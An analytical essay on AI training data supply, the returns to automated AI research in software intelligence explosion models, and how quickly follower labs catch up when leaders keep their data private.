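More recent compute figures from Mohri and colleagues suggest that one of the largest pretraining runs needs about 220 trillion tokens at 600 tokens per parameter, nearly three quarters of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If compute grows 5× a year and the ratio stays the same, the number of tokens needed grows by √5, or about 2.2×, a year and exceeds the stock within about five months. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute needs only 41 trillion tokens, and at the same growth rate the number needed would reach the limit in about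 two and a half years. Developers can postpone either date by training on model-written text.

Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before, partly because filtering improved. In 2022 an earlier version of the study predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. The later version moved that date to 2028. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could beat collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold. Experiments with repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. So although filtering uses up easy improvements, it has also made more of the web worth training on.

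Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to stop when the text runs out. Developers could keep enlarging their models while the corpus stays the same size, which might be as useful as another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. After that they would need something new, such as synthetic data, learning from images and video, or methods that learn more from each token. The researchers expect some of these to succeed because a shortage would attract investment. That is reasonable, but forecasters can't get a yearly gain from it.

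New data may come from sources that filtering can't reach. In his July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, Depue argues that much useful knowledge is in company records or only in people's heads. He expects developers to license these records and pay experts to produce more data. He also thinks each additional dataset will become more valuable as models improve, because a small gain could turn a system that does 99% of a job into one that does all of it. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* likewise argues that most useful data is private and still unused. OpenMined develops tools for using private data, so it has an interest in this view.

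Private data may be hard to get, though. A reader of Depue's essay replied that companies with valuable records will mostly refuse to let AI labs keep them, and that many publishers regret the deals they made with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. OpenMined mentions a ChatGPT feature that connects to a company's internal files, but consulting documents is different from training on them. Access to the files may make the model more useful to that company without reducing the compute needed to train the next model.

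The evidence on environments for reinforcement learning is mixed too. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that a shortage of useful environments was holding back this kind of training, but that companies were making more of them fast enough to catch up with the available compute. A year later, Depue wrote that laboratories were running out of hard tasks. Both could be right, since old tasks become too easy to learn from as models get stronger.

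Forecasters should therefore separate gains from re-sorting the web, which will probably slow down, from gains that require new data. Gains from new data may continue, but predicting them means predicting budgets. Depue expects annual spending on data to rise from about $7 billion to more than $100 billion by 2030, nearly doubling every year. Even if spending grows that fast, the gain from each dollar could fall.

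### What happens if AI systems do the research?

If AI systems take over AI research, better software would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could improve the software further. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) study whether this loop could accelerate without more hardware. Their definition of a software intelligence explosion includes improvements in data.

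The answer depends largely on the returns to software research, r. If doubling the cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, then at r = 1 efficiency also doubles, and at r = 2 it quadruples. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation from growth economics to show why 1 is the threshold:

growth rate of A = θ × A^−β × E^λ

A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get to find as efficiency rises, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and r is λ/β. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

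If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and in theory infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first. In practice, something else would limit them. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so progress slows down.

Estimates of r from other kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record the effect of every change. The estimate from these data is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software are above 1, but they rely on much less data.

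For language models, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They use OpenAI's figures since late 2022. In natural logarithms, its compute spending grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85. Giving compute a weight of 0.67 and staff the remaining 0.33, inputs grew by about 1.15 a year. Efficiency gains of 3× a year correspond to growth of 1.1, so r is about 0.95. Changing only the past rate of progress gives these values:

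| Past efficiency gain per year | r | r if compute for experiments stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 3× | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50× | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Raising the estimate of past progress from 3× to 10× a year moves r from just below the threshold of 1 to well above it. The last column accounts for automated researchers still needing chips to run experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, only the labour part of research effort can grow, which cuts r to about a third of its value. Past progress would then have to exceed about 30× a year to put r above 1. The 1.57× row is only illustrative, since it combines a small-scale rate for public methods with the growth of one company's research inputs.

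In this calculation, r is proportional to the logarithm of the past gain, so if data contributed half of that logarithm, it also contributed half of r. At 10× a year, r is 2.0, and data and algorithms would each account for 1.0 of it. r stays at 2.0 if automated researchers can improve data as effectively as algorithms. But if past data gains came from buying answers and licensing archives, or from pages that nobody can select a second time, more researchers won't reproduce them. r could then be as low as 1.0, even before the correction for fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their model has no input for data. Including the growth in data budgets could lower r further.

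They therefore think that an explosion could be less likely if data quality turns out to be the main source of progress. But they also point out that AI systems could filter text, check answers, write more varied problems and help build environments. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly remarks that many past improvements in corpora look like ones automated researchers could find by testing.

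Small tests take little compute. Wang and colleagues needed about 110 H100 hours to test a candidate text for Ultra-FineWeb, so a company with 10,000 H100s could run about 2,000 similar tests a day. But results from small runs may not hold in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don’t look good at large scale". The best filter, for example, tends to get looser as compute grows, so an automated researcher that relied on small tests could choose a filter that is too strict for a large run.

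A study by Whitfill and Wu, which Ho and Whitfill cite, suggests that this could be a serious limit. It finds that researchers can substitute for compute if useful experiments can be small, but that the two are strong complements if experiments have to be near frontier size. In that case, extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

Ho argues that compute bottlenecks may matter less for data, but his argument is about a different use of compute, the final training run. Progress from running inventions such as the transformer at larger scale would stop if training runs stopped growing, whereas better data might raise performance without a larger run. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that better reinforcement learning environments alone might even produce an explosion, although he adds that gains from data could depend on scale too. Even if he is right about the final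 run, developers would still need compute to find out which environments or filters work.

Time is another limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that r above 1 may not be enough, because some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Data research seems better suited to parallel work than most research, since a company can test many filters at once. But if the next set of filters depends on the results, each round still takes as long as a training run.

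Forecasters who consider the same limits still reach very different conclusions. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt's median estimate is that software improvements in the first year after full automation would be worth about a millionfold increase in effective compute. He treats this as about five years of normal progress at 15× a year, the product of 5× growth in physical compute and 3× growth in efficiency. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a year at about 15%.

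Experiments could narrow this disagreement. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The contest fixes the training text, so this estimate reflects only the returns to improving the model. A similar contest that fixed the model and let people or agents choose the text would show how quickly the returns to data research diminish.

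### How quickly can others catch up?

The leader and its followers can both use a published data filter immediately. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho argues that a shared improvement leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged, because both sides benefit equally. But the improvement still helps followers reach a capability that the leader already has. How much secrecy about data slows followers down depends on whether their own compute is growing.

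For example, suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute the leader used for its current model, and efficiency improves 10× a year. In the last column, half of that gain (on a log scale) comes from data the leader keeps to itself, so the follower gets only 3.2× a year.

| Follower's compute | Time to match the leader's current model, all gains public | Time, half the gains private |
|---|---|---|
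| Fixed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Growing 5× a year | 7 months | 10 months |

Keeping the data secret delays the growing company by three months and the company with a fixed budget by a year. Secrecy would therefore delay small groups more than well-funded rivals, unless the small groups can learn from a strong model's outputs.

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a similar pattern for open and closed models, in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with a new method and others work out what it did and catch up. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months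 of OpenAI's first.

Copying takes time even when the method is known. Ho notes in Epoch AI's essay that a follower still has to do a training run, which might take three months, while the leader moves further ahead. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final runs, so they evidently still have to find out what works, even when they learn from others.

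A secret corpus is harder to copy than a published design. Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters and code. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the company described how it collected the training data but didn't release the datasets. A rival can copy the architecture from the code, but it has to rebuild the corpus from the description or train on the model's outputs. Ho roughly estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The leading developer can also prevent rivals from doing this by keeping its strongest model private or choosing who may use it.

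If a gain comes from an expensive corpus, a laboratory that wants to match it has to pay for the data as well as know the training method. Depue expects this to make models less alike. He argues that laboratories trained on much the same internet data until recently, but now buy different data. He credits focused data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. He offers no measurements that separate the effect of data from other causes. If he is right, how far a laboratory lags behind the leader will increasingly depend on the subject.

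So a single figure for the gap between leaders and followers can mislead. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios presents this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink, but Amodei's estimate was about cyber capabilities. A follower could match the leaders on general benchmarks while lacking the specialised data behind their strongest skills.
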